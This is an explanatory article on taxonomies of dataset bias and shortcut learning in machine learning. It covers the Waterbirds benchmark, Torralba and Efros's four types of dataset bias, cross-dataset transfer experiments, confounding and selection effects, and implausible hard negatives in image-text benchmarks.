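# Taxonomies of dataset bias and shortcut types in machine learning

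## What is a shortcut, and what can a taxonomy of shortcuts sort?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change, because it relies on something that only tends to accompany the right answer. The usual example is an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them. Most photographs of cows show a pasture, so the rule usually works, but it fails on a picture of a cow on a beach. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey by David Steinmann and colleagues, lists similar failures in medical imaging, language processing, and manufacturing. In the manufacturing example, a model for predicting the quality of sheet metal relied on production speed instead of the forces on the metal.

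Researchers have sorted such cases in several ways. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros distinguished four types of dataset bias. Later researchers have sorted cases by the causal structure behind the misleading cue, by how information leaks into a dataset, or by the kind of rule the model learns. These schemes do not all sort the same thing, and a few terms and a worked example will make the differences easier to see.

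### Training and testing

Supervised training starts from examples. Each example pairs an input x, say a photograph, with a label y, the answer the model should give. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong a prediction is, and ordinary training looks for the model settings θ with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

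This procedure is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The formula doesn't specify how the model should reach its answers. A photograph usually has several properties, called *cues*, that a model could use to predict the label, and the model can use any combination of them that lowers the average loss.

To check the result, developers usually shuffle their data and hold part of it back. They train the model on the rest, and its score on the held-out part indicates whether it has learned anything beyond the particular examples it saw. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) states the assumption behind this test, which is that both parts come from the same distribution because the same process generated and sampled them. Such an in-distribution test catches memorization, but it cannot catch a shortcut, because a random split leaves every cue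 about as tightly linked to the label in the test part as in the training part. A rule that uses the wrong cue can therefore score as well as a rule that uses the right one.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels, or by location. A small fully connected network did very well on new images of the same kind but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, which showed that it had learned location. They needed an out-of-distribution test to find this out, meaning a test on data that differ systematically from the training data.

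### The Waterbirds benchmark

Ordinary photographs rarely allow such control, so researchers also build datasets in which they set the correlation themselves. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the one that appears most often in this literature. The researchers cut birds out of photographs labelled by species and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

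Label and background together make four groups. The training counts below come from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), and the test counts come from *ExMap* (2024). The last column is simple arithmetic for a hypothetical model that uses only the background.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
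|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 5,794 | 95.0%, weighted by training shares |

The imaginary model ignores birds and is still right about 95% of the time on data like the training data. Its *worst-group accuracy*, its lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cue, is zero.

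The average in the bottom row depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background in the test set because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure accuracy. When they report an average, they weight the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training data, so that the average estimates performance on data like the training data. Without this weighting, the background-only rule would score 50% on the test set. Roder and Schweighofer report the unweighted average, so the two papers' averages are not comparable.

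Real models do better than the imaginary one, but they show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on test images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. This gap is easy to miss in the average, because waterbirds on land carry so little weight that a model could misclassify all of them and lose little more than one point. More recent ERM runs score higher on the worst group, with 74.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments and 73.9% in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which starts from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. The CLIP-based model fell to 18.7% when the background matched the class in every training image.

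A low worst-group score suggests a shortcut but doesn't quite prove one. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, so a model may default to "landbird" when its prediction is uncertain, whatever the background. Isolating the effect of the background requires comparing the model's predictions for the same kind of bird on land and on water.

Why would a model use the background at all, when the bird is in plain view? Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out the answer for a simplified linear model. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the bird's appearance points to the right class with probability p, the background does so with probability ρ, and the two err independently of each other. Logistic regression with unlimited data then gives each cue a vote equal to its log-odds:

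$$\text{appearance: } \log\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{background: } \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

At ρ = 0.95, the background contributes log-odds of 2.94. If appearance is right 99% of the time, it contributes 4.60 and determines the prediction wherever the two disagree. If appearance is right only 90% of the time, perhaps because many birds are small or blurred, it contributes 2.20 and the background determines the prediction instead. The model then gets 95% of all images right but every image with a misleading background wrong. Ignoring the background would raise accuracy on the misleading images from 0% to 90% but lower average accuracy from 95% to 90%. No rule has a lower average error on these data, so the model is correct by the standard used to train it.

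Alavi also treats training data in which appearance and background both match the label every time. Each cue's vote then grows with the square of its magnitude in the input, so a large enough background can outvote the bird's appearance even though appearance, the intended cue, has no noise.

### Bias, correlation, shortcut, confounder

Writers often use "dataset bias", "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" interchangeably. Steinmann and colleagues, for example, cite several papers that call spurious correlations dataset biases. Distinguishing these terms is useful because they refer to different things.

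*Dataset bias* is a systematic difference between a dataset and the situations it should represent, and even an error-free learner would absorb it. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link in the data between the label and a cue that is irrelevant to the intended task. A *shortcut* is a rule a model learns that relies on a spurious correlation, so it works well only while the correlation holds.

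Every shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, but dataset bias and spurious correlation can each occur without the other. If every photograph in a collection of landbirds and waterbirds was taken on a sunny day, the collection is biased, but sunshine is not correlated with the label. Waterbirds spend more of their time near water than landbirds do, so even a representative sample of photographs would contain a correlation between bird and background. Steinmann and colleagues call such correlations world-induced, as opposed to those that distorted sampling creates.

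A spurious correlation does not have to become a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons. The ERM results of Sagawa and colleagues are a similar example, with a single architecture and training set. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0% after full training, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% when they stopped after one pass through the data. Average accuracy changed much less (97.3%, 95.7% and 93.8%), and the correlation in the data was 95% throughout.

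Researchers disagree somewhat about how to define "spurious". *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey by Ye and colleagues, uses the term for attributes that do not predict the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious, since a spurious correlation can have a coefficient of one. The 100% version of Waterbirds supports their objection, because the background predicts the label perfectly in training but is still irrelevant to the type of bird.

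In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without causation, which arises by chance or through a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious in this sense, yet anyone could use it to make decent predictions. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. Far more objected to a correlation because it does not generalize (44%) or is not relevant to the task (36%). Others objected because it does harm (28%) or because a human would not use it (18%). A paper could be counted under more than one of these reasons.

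The term "confounder" causes more practical trouble. In causal inference, it means a common cause of two variables. Suppose, as Steinmann and colleagues do, that a bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. Then build and abilities are the confounder, and the background is one of their effects. Many machine-learning papers instead use the word for the feature the shortcut relies on, which here is the background. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping "confounder" for the common cause. This is sound advice, because someone who adjusted for the confounder in the causal sense would here remove the evidence the classifier should use.

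### Spurious for which task?

The phrase "irrelevant to the task as intended" means that whether a cue is spurious depends on what somebody wants the model to do. If the task is to predict the habitat instead of the bird from the same photographs, the background becomes the intended evidence and the bird becomes the spurious cue. A model that predicts "water" whenever it detects a gull will fail on a gull in a forest.

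The choice of labels can determine which parts of an image count as relevant without anyone noticing. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, that shows an angler holding up a tench and is labelled "tench". The available labels include "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so everything in the picture except the fish becomes irrelevant.

It follows that nobody can identify a shortcut from the training data alone. Alavi, following earlier work by Lin and colleagues, states this formally by saying that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which cue will remain reliable. Identifying a shortcut therefore also requires a statement of the task and of the conditions in which the model will work. Bell and Wang add that "generalizes" is an incomplete predicate, since no rule survives every possible change in the data and papers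 rarely specify which changes are meant. But once a developer has decided that the label is the type of bird and that the model will have to classify gulls in car parks, whether the background will mislead it is a question of fact.

### What there is to sort

A taxonomy in this field can sort how the data came about, the resulting statistical or causal relation between cue and label, or the rule a model then learned. Torralba and Efros's four types mostly concern how datasets are made, as does the division into world-induced and sampling-induced correlations. The relation between cue and label can be classified by how strong it is, whether a common cause lies behind it, and whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Geirhos and colleagues classify learned rules by which tests they pass.

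These can vary independently. Imagine three datasets with the counts in the table above. In the first, photographers took pictures of birds in their habitats. The second is Waterbirds, where a quota fixed the backgrounds. In the third, the scenery varies at random, but a photographer's signature appears on 95% of the waterbird pictures and 5% of the landbird pictures. A model that relied wholly on the scenery, or on the signature in the third dataset, would get the same score each time. But the datasets have different histories, and their correlations have different causes. The birds' way of life accounts for the correlation in the first dataset, while only the experimenters' quota accounts for it in Waterbirds.

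For someone who builds or repairs models, a distinction between types of shortcut is worth drawing if it changes what that person should do. The difference between a signature and a landscape matters because one can often crop out a signature. The difference between a correlation of 95% and one of 100% also matters. Roder and Schweighofer tested deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer of a network on data with equal numbers from each group. At 95%, when the training data included the two small groups, it raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 74.9% to 90.7%. At 100%, those groups were missing, so there was nothing to balance, and it reached only 15.1%, below ERM's 33.4%. Their own method, which pastes birds onto new backgrounds and so needs no counterexamples, still reached about 92%. If two types of shortcut call for the same remedy, a practitioner can treat them as one,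 even if their origins differ.

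## What did the 2011 dataset-bias framework distinguish and measure?

By the mid-2000s, researchers in object recognition were comparing their methods on a few shared image collections, and some had begun to doubt what the scores meant. In *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, Ponce, Berg and colleagues (2006) examined Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of 101 kinds of object that had become the standard test. Torralba, a co-author, resized the pictures to the same dimensions and averaged those in each class. Many of the averages were still recognizable, because the objects tended to sit in the middle of the frame, at a similar size and in a stock pose. If the objects had varied freely in position and pose, the averages would have been nearly uniform blurs. A method could do well on such pictures and still fail when the size or viewpoint changed.

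The PASCAL challenge of 2005, a competition in recognizing motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people, used one test set from the same sources as the training images and another from new sources, including Google image search. The entries did worse on the new images, partly because of the backgrounds. Ponce and colleagues describe an experiment in which a classifier received only the background of each image. This was often enough to identify the category in test images from the old sources, but it was much less useful in images from the new sources, where the classifier did little better than chance on bicycles. Ponce and colleagues recommended collections with more variation in pose, size, occlusion and setting, but they did not sort the faults they had found into types.

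### Four suspected causes

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros observed that researchers had built each new dataset in reaction to the flaws of earlier ones, then repeated much the same flaws because they lacked a clear understanding of the types and sources of bias. They listed, in a single paragraph, four likely reasons why a classifier trained on one dataset does badly on others.

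*Selection bias* arises because a dataset favours particular kinds of images, such as street scenes, nature scenes or whatever a keyword search returns. *Capture bias* arises because photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways. The object is almost always in the centre, and nearly all the mugs that Google Image Search returned had the handle on the right. *Category or label bias* arises because many categories have vague boundaries, so one labeller writes "grass" where another writes "lawn". *Negative set bias* concerns the examples of what a category is not. If the pictures without cars don't represent the rest of the world well, a car classifier trained on them may be overconfident and bad at telling cars from other things.

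The distinction between selection and capture bias is blurry even within the paper. In the introduction, Torralba and Efros call the difference between urban and rural scenes, or between professional and amateur photographs, a capture bias, but a few pages later they cite the same passage as evidence of selection bias. The distinction may not always matter. The mugs' handles may point right because photographers turn them that way or because the search engine ranks such pictures first, but flipping half the images from left to right would correct the imbalance in either case.

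Label bias can be just as hard to tell from selection bias. Torralba and Efros imagine a dataset that defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, and point out that no reasonable algorithm could learn from it that a family sedan seen from the side is also a car. The annotators may have defined the category that narrowly, or the dataset may just lack images of other cars. Unless sedans appear among the negative examples, the training data look the same in both cases.

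### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros first tested whether datasets differ recognizably. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries, to identify which collection an image came from. Its input was only a simple summary of each image, such as a tiny thumbnail or a tally of edge directions. On 300 new images per collection, the best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

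Some of this is unsurprising, since the collections had different purposes. One consisted of household objects photographed in a laboratory. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test with only cars, cropped from the images of five collections. The classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Differences among the most distinctive crops may explain this. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) reported 84.7% accuracy with a modern network on three much larger web collections, against 33.3% for guessing. However, *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) traced part of such accuracy to marks that resizing leaves in an image.

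A high score in this game is evidence of dataset bias, but it doesn't show that a car classifier would make errors, because the property that identifies a dataset may have no link to the label. The sunshine in the imaginary collection of bird photographs is one such property.

### Testing across datasets

To find out whether the differences do harm, Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. They complained that virtually no papers did this, though they later acknowledged "a few heroic efforts" on the paper's web page. They chose six datasets that all had labelled cars and people. For finding images that contain a car, they trained each classifier on 500 images with a car and 2,000 without. They then tested it on 50 images with a car and 1,000 without from each dataset, and averaged the results of 20 runs.

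The score is average precision (AP), which reaches 100 when the classifier ranks every image with a car above every image without one. A random ranking would score about 5 here. The last column of the table gives the average score of the five classifiers trained on other datasets.

| Dataset | Its classifier on its own test images | Its classifier on the other five test sets | The other five classifiers on its test images |
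|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 35.2 | 32.6 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 34.1 |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Average AP fell from 53.4 when classifiers were tested on the dataset they were trained on to 27.5 when they were tested on other datasets, a drop of 48%. Torralba and Efros remark that such a drop would turn a method that ranked first in the PASCAL competition into one of the worst. Caltech-101 and MSRC inflate the average somewhat, since both are easy for classifiers trained on them, but the mean for the other four datasets still fell from 38.7 to 22.6, a 42% drop.

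Torralba and Efros calculate a drop for each dataset by comparing a classifier's score on the dataset it was trained on with its score on the others. These drops need careful interpretation because they depend on both the quality of the training data and the difficulty of the test images. PASCAL's drop is only 7%, but that is because its classifier scored 44.2 on Caltech-101, where the pictures are easy, which made up for its 10.1 on SUN09. When all the classifiers were tested on PASCAL's images, so that the difficulty was the same, those trained on other datasets scored 36% below the one trained on PASCAL. In the task of finding people, ImageNet's classifier even scored 63% higher on the other datasets than on its own, because it did so well on Caltech-101 and MSRC.

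Any of the four types of bias could have contributed to the 26-point drop, and Torralba and Efros don't divide the drop among them. Moving a classifier from MSRC to SUN09 simultaneously changes the scenes, the viewpoints, the annotators' definition of a car and the set of pictures without cars. To isolate label bias, for example, one team would have had to relabel all six datasets by the same rules. Torralba and Efros are therefore cautious about the causes, writing that there is "clearly" some selection bias and "probably" some capture bias.

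The total may also be too small. Nobody can compare a dataset directly with the visual world, because any sample of the world would be another dataset with its own biases. Testing across datasets reveals only how they differ from one another. If photographers everywhere put the object in the centre, a classifier that relies on this will do equally well on all six collections. Torralba and Efros concede that capture bias might be similar across datasets, so it is the type their experiment is most likely to miss.

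### Changing only the negatives

Negative set bias is the only type that got its own experiment. The experiment used detection, where the classifier judges boxes within an image instead of the whole image. Torralba and Efros trained a car detector on each dataset and tested it twice on cars from the same dataset. In one test the negatives, which are boxes without cars, came from that dataset, and in the other they came from all six datasets combined. Both tests used the same number of negatives so that chance performance would not change.

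With the mixed negatives, AP fell by 20% for SUN09, 18% for LabelMe and 16% for PASCAL. The new negatives evidently included things that these detectors mistook for cars. AP stayed at 97.7 for Caltech-101 and rose by 8% for ImageNet. It fell by 6% for MSRC, although the paper's text lists MSRC among the datasets without a drop. A similar test on detecting people gave similar results.

A detector's score can stay stable when the negative examples change, even if its original negatives were poor. Torralba and Efros attribute ImageNet's stable score to the variety of its negatives, but they think Caltech-101 and MSRC were too easy for the change to matter. They also left open whether any dataset had enough negatives to, for instance, make a boat classifier rely on the boat rather than the water.

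Averaged over the six datasets, changing the negatives lowered AP by 5.9 points. Full cross-dataset testing of car detectors lowered it by 27.6 points, from 72.4 to 44.8. The paper prints this as a 48% drop, but the figures give 38%. The ratio of the two drops, about a fifth, isn't a reliable estimate of how much of the loss negative set bias causes. The combined set still contained some negatives from each detector's own training dataset, and the effects of new cars and new negatives may not simply add up. The imported negatives also reflected the scenery and camera habits of their own datasets, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate negative set bias from selection and capture bias.

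### The price of borrowed data

Torralba and Efros also expressed the total in a form that somebody planning a dataset could use. Let A(i→j, n) be the AP on dataset j after training on n examples from dataset i. The value of one example from i on dataset j is then the number α for which

$$A(j \to j,\, n) = A(i \to j,\, n/\alpha)$$

If α is 0.5, two training examples from another dataset are worth one from the test set's own dataset. For cars, a LabelMe example was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example on the PASCAL test. Because performance grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, improving a detector takes many more examples, especially if they come from another dataset. Improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL cars by perhaps 10% AP would take about ten times as many PASCAL cars or, by the 2011 paper's estimate, 50,000 cars from LabelMe.

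Every borrowed example was worth less than a native one, and on Caltech-101 the cars from other collections were worth nothing. The rates depended on the direction of borrowing. A PASCAL car was worth 0.88 of an ImageNet car on ImageNet, while an ImageNet car was worth only 0.40 of a PASCAL car on PASCAL. Torralba and Efros describe the value of existing datasets for training real-world systems as "better than nothing, but not by much". A developer can use such a rate to decide whether to borrow data or collect more, without knowing which type of bias produced it, but can't use it to work out how to improve the borrowed data.

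### Remedies for three types

The paper ends with advice for dataset builders that differs by type of bias. Torralba and Efros recommend reducing selection bias by drawing images from several sources, such as search engines in different countries. They suggest it would be even better to start with a large collection of unannotated images and crowdsource the labels. For capture bias, they recommend flipping the images, shifting them slightly or cropping them automatically, though flipping also reverses any text in the image.

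To reduce negative set bias, "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" proposes adding negatives from other datasets, or running standard algorithms over a huge unlabelled collection to find images they mistake for the category. People would then remove any true examples from these hard negatives. But the resulting dataset would be biased against the algorithms used to build it.

Torralba and Efros say this advice covers "each type of bias", but they offer none for label bias. Their remedy for selection bias may even make label bias worse, because a crowd includes more people who can disagree about whether to label something "grass" or "lawn". They also did not test whether any of these measures would reduce the drop in performance between datasets.

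### One correction per dataset

A year later, Torralba and Efros joined a team that tried to correct the bias during training. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, started from a linear classifier, which gives each image feature a weight. They split the weights for dataset i into two parts:

$$w_i = w_{vw} + \Delta_i$$

The vector w_vw (for "visual world") is the same for all datasets, and Δ_i is a correction for dataset i alone. With L_i(w) as the total error of the weights w on the training images of dataset i, the method minimizes

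$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w_{vw}\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|^2 + C_1\sum_i L_i(w_{vw}) + C_2\sum_i L_i(w_{vw}+\Delta_i)$$

The C₁ term trains the shared weights to work on every dataset, and the C₂ term trains each dataset's corrected weights to work on that dataset. A large λ forces the corrections towards zero, leaving one classifier for the pooled data. At λ = 0 the corrections are not penalized, so each dataset can have its own classifier. For a new dataset, the method uses only the shared weights.

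Khosla and colleagues tested this on four datasets and five kinds of object. With one dataset held out for testing, the shared weights beat an ordinary classifier trained on the pooled data in 24 of 25 reported cases, by 2.8% on average. For detection, the gain was only 0.7%. On datasets that contributed training images, the shared weights reached an AP of 0.709 for cars, against 0.699 for the pooled classifier. Separate classifiers, each trained only on its own dataset, did best at 0.743, even though the pooled classifier had more training data.

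The corrections contained information about their datasets. When Khosla and colleagues used them to play Name That Dataset, the corrections mostly succeeded without having been trained for the task, although LabelMe's correction identified SUN09's pictures of people slightly better than SUN09's own did. But each dataset has a single correction, which combines everything that distinguishes the dataset from the others. For cars, SUN09's correction gave weight to the sky and Caltech-101's to the centre of the image. Torralba and Efros would presumably have called the first selection bias and the second capture bias, but the method treats both in the same way. It needs no taxonomy, but it does need training data from several datasets and a record of which dataset each image came from.

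### The same questions with deep features

These experiments all used hand-designed image features. By 2015, researchers commonly used features from a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, and some hoped that these would solve the problem. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, tested such features on twelve datasets. The results depended on the object. For a car classifier trained on MSRC photographs and tested on the toy cars in ETH80, switching from hand-designed to deep features raised the score from 9.7 to 93.8. The same change raised a cow classifier's score only from 2.4 to 10.4.

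Tommasi and colleagues also came closer than earlier work to separating the drop into its sources. They trained cow classifiers on four datasets and tested each on the other three. Then they repeated the test with cows from the other datasets but negatives from the dataset the classifier was trained on. The averages below are calculated from their results with deep features.

| Training dataset | AP at home | AP elsewhere, new cows and new negatives | AP elsewhere, new cows and home negatives |
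|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 46.6 | 40.9 | 38.1 |
| SUN | 40.1 | 16.2 | 27.3 |
| ETH80 | 90.1 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| MSRC | 97.7 | 21.3 | 57.3 |

Keeping the home negatives recovered almost half of the lost points for MSRC and hardly any for ETH80, and it slightly lowered the score for PASCAL. The share of the drop due to the negatives therefore varies by dataset, even for one kind of animal and one set of features. The numbers are also rough, because each classifier had 30 cow images for training and 18 for testing. The rest of the drop still combines selection, capture and label bias. Tommasi and colleagues did not try to separate selection from capture bias. They leave selection bias out of their list of causes and write that what statisticians call sample selection bias mainly corresponds to capture bias.

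They objected to the percentage drop as a measure because it hides the starting point. Losing 75% of a perfect score is not the same as losing 75% of a poor one. Their own results bear this out. On 40 classes that several datasets share, a classifier trained on the dataset Caltech256 lost 51.5% of its accuracy elsewhere with hand-designed features and 47.9% with deep ones, which looks like a small improvement. In absolute terms, its loss grew from 13 points to 35, because the deep features had raised its accuracy at home from 25% to 73%. They proposed using the difference in points instead, rescaled as

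$$CD = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{home} - \text{elsewhere})/100}}$$

A value above 0.5 indicates bias, but even a fall from 100 to 0 gives only 0.73. Like the percentage, the value measures total bias.

In this retest, the split into shared weights and corrections still mostly helped with hand-designed features, but with deep features it usually did worse than pooling the data. Tommasi and colleagues suspect that more detailed features leave the datasets with less in common for the shared weights to capture. A cruder method worked better. The classifier labels images from the new dataset, then trains on the ones it is most confident about. This requires images from the new dataset, but not their labels.

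*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) goes further in separating the causes of the drop. The researchers scored object detectors only on categories that the training and test datasets share, so missing or differently named categories could not lower the score. Performance still fell sharply. A detector trained on Objects365 scored 0.198 on that dataset and 0.046 on COCO, where 1 is a perfect score. The researchers conclude that appearance and capture bias matter as well as mismatched categories. But some of the remaining drop may come from annotation rules, because two datasets can share the category "car" and differ on which cars to mark. The researchers list annotation policy among the factors that affect how well a detector transfers.

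## How do confounding, selection and negative examples tie a cue to a label?

Torralba and Efros's four types correspond to the steps at which a dataset can go wrong, but they don't explain how a fault at one of those steps makes a cue predict the label. Grass can predict the label "cow", for example, even though we can treat neither as a cause of the other. Two things that don't affect each other can be linked only by chance, through a common cause, or through a selection that depends on both.

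### A common cause

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. With a common cause, two arrows leave the same variable:

grass ← place → cow

Suppose photographers take 500 pictures on farms and 500 in towns. On farms, 80% of the pictures show grass and 80% show a cow, and the two occur independently. In towns, both figures are 20%, again independently. The farms then yield 320 pictures of a cow on grass, 80 of a cow without grass, 80 of grass without a cow and 20 of neither. The towns yield 20, 80, 80 and 320, respectively.

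In the pooled collection, a cow appears in 340 of the 500 pictures with grass (68%) and in 160 of the 500 without (32%). Grass predicts cows because pictures with grass are more likely to come from a farm. Among the farm pictures, a cow appears in 80% of those with grass and 80% of those without, so the link disappears once the place is known.

Place is the confounder here. A classifier that relies on grass will fail in a region where farmers keep their cattle indoors.

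### Selection on the cue and the label

With selection, the arrows point the other way:

grass → kept in the dataset ← cow

A variable with two arrows pointing into it is called a *collider*. Its causes may be unrelated in the world but become related among cases that share one value of the collider. Suppose a collector keeps only the pictures that show a cow or grass. Any picture in the collection without grass must then show a cow, even if cows and grass were unrelated before the selection.

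Search engines select less strictly. This example starts with 1,000 images, 250 for each combination of cow or no cow and grass or no grass. A search for cows favours typical pictures, so it keeps 80% of the cows on grass and 20% of the cows on other backgrounds. It keeps half of the images without a cow, whatever the background. The last row of the table adds 375 images of grass without cows.

| Images | Cow on grass | Cow elsewhere | Empty grass | Neither | Cow present, given grass | Cow present, given no grass |
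|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| After the search | 200 | 50 | 125 | 125 | 62% | 29% |
| With 375 more of empty grass | 200 | 50 | 500 | 125 | 29% | 29% |

The odds ratio gives a general rule for when selection creates a link. Let n be the number of images of each kind and s the share that the search keeps, with subscripts for cow (c) or no cow (0) and for grass (g) or no grass (0). The odds ratio after selection is

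$$\frac{n_{cg}\,n_{00}}{n_{c0}\,n_{0g}} \times \frac{s_{cg}\,s_{00}}{s_{c0}\,s_{0g}}$$

The first fraction is the odds ratio before selection, and a value of 1 means cue and label are unrelated. In the example, the second fraction is (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.5) = 4, so the search creates an association between a cue and a label that were previously unrelated.

Selection on both variables doesn't always do this. Suppose a search keeps 80% of images of cows on grass, 40% of cows elsewhere, 40% of grass without cows, and 20% of images with neither. It is more likely to keep images with cows and images with grass. But a cow doubles an image's chance of being kept whether or not there is grass, so the second fraction is 1. A cow then appears in 67% of the kept images with grass and 67% of those without.

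A single dataset can combine confounding and selection. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) mentions collections of coronavirus genomes, in which samples from the United States and the United Kingdom dominate. This selection effect can mislead researchers about how the virus travelled. Developed countries can also bring confounders into the same data, because air connections affect how a virus spreads.

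### Repairing the link with negatives

The 375 extra images work because they give the negatives the same mix of backgrounds as the positives. The search left four times as many images of cows on grass as of cows elsewhere, so the negatives need the same ratio of grass to other backgrounds. With 125 negatives that show neither cow nor grass, the collection needs 500 images of empty grass, which is 375 more than the 125 it already has.

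In this example, the search distorted the positives, since it treated both kinds of cow-free image alike. Negative set bias can produce the same odds ratio through selection among the negatives. Suppose another search keeps half of all cow images, but only 20% of the empty grass images and 80% of the other cow-free images. This leaves 125 images of cows on grass, 125 of cows elsewhere, 50 of empty grass and 200 with neither. A cow appears in 71% of the images with grass and 38% of those without. Adding 150 images of empty grass lowers the first figure to 38%, which matches the second.

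Neither repair needs new pictures of cows, which helps because empty pastures are much easier to find than cows on beaches. The same reasoning applies to Torralba and Efros's concern about boats, since pictures of open water without a boat make the water less useful as a cue.

However, the first repair lowers the share of cow images from 50% to 29%, which makes a model more likely to predict "no cow" when it is uncertain. It also leaves the model only 50 pictures of cows away from grass to learn from.

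The number of negatives needed also grows quickly with the skew. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds appear on water about 19 times as often as on land. Making the background independent of the label without changing the waterbirds would take about 65,800 more landbirds on water. Enlarging each class's smaller group to match its larger one would take only 4,315 new images, although 1,001 of these would have to be waterbirds on land.

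New negatives can also introduce a new cue. If all 375 images of empty grass came from one website that prints its logo in the corner, the logo would become a perfect sign that there is no cow.

### Implausible negatives

Researchers have repeatedly run into this last problem with models that match images to text, such as CLIP. Many benchmarks test whether such a model captures how words combine. They pair an image with a correct caption and a *hard negative*, a wrong caption that differs from the correct one in some detail, such as which of two people is wearing white.

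Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that the image was often unnecessary for picking the right caption. Earlier benchmarks had used rules to replace, swap or shuffle words to make the negatives, or wrong captions, which produced captions about olives inside a plate or grass eating a horse. Hsieh and colleagues tried two models that read only the captions, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, these text-only models outscored the best of 17 versions of CLIP. Hardly any of the odd captions in the benchmarks were correct, so a model could use oddness to identify the wrong ones.

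SugarCrepe introduced a benchmark of the same name, for which ChatGPT wrote fluent and sensible negatives and people removed those that happened to describe the image correctly. The remaining caption pairs were then balanced by plausibility and grammar. Each pair was placed on a grid according to how much higher the correct caption scored than the wrong one on each measure, and each cell kept as many pairs as the cell on the opposite side of zero. The correct caption was then no more likely than the wrong one to have the higher score, and both blind models fell to between 49% and 50%.

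The balancing depended on the new captions. In the older benchmarks, the plausibility gap almost always favoured the correct caption, so the opposite cells would have been nearly empty and balancing would have thrown out most of the data.

SugarCrepe also cast doubt on the popular method of fine-tuning CLIP to reject hard negatives. Training with word-replacement negatives raised accuracy on a rule-made test of the same kind to 95%, compared with 77% for ordinary fine-tuning. On SugarCrepe's replacement captions, the scores were 88% and 85%. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned to detect the artifacts of rule-made captions.

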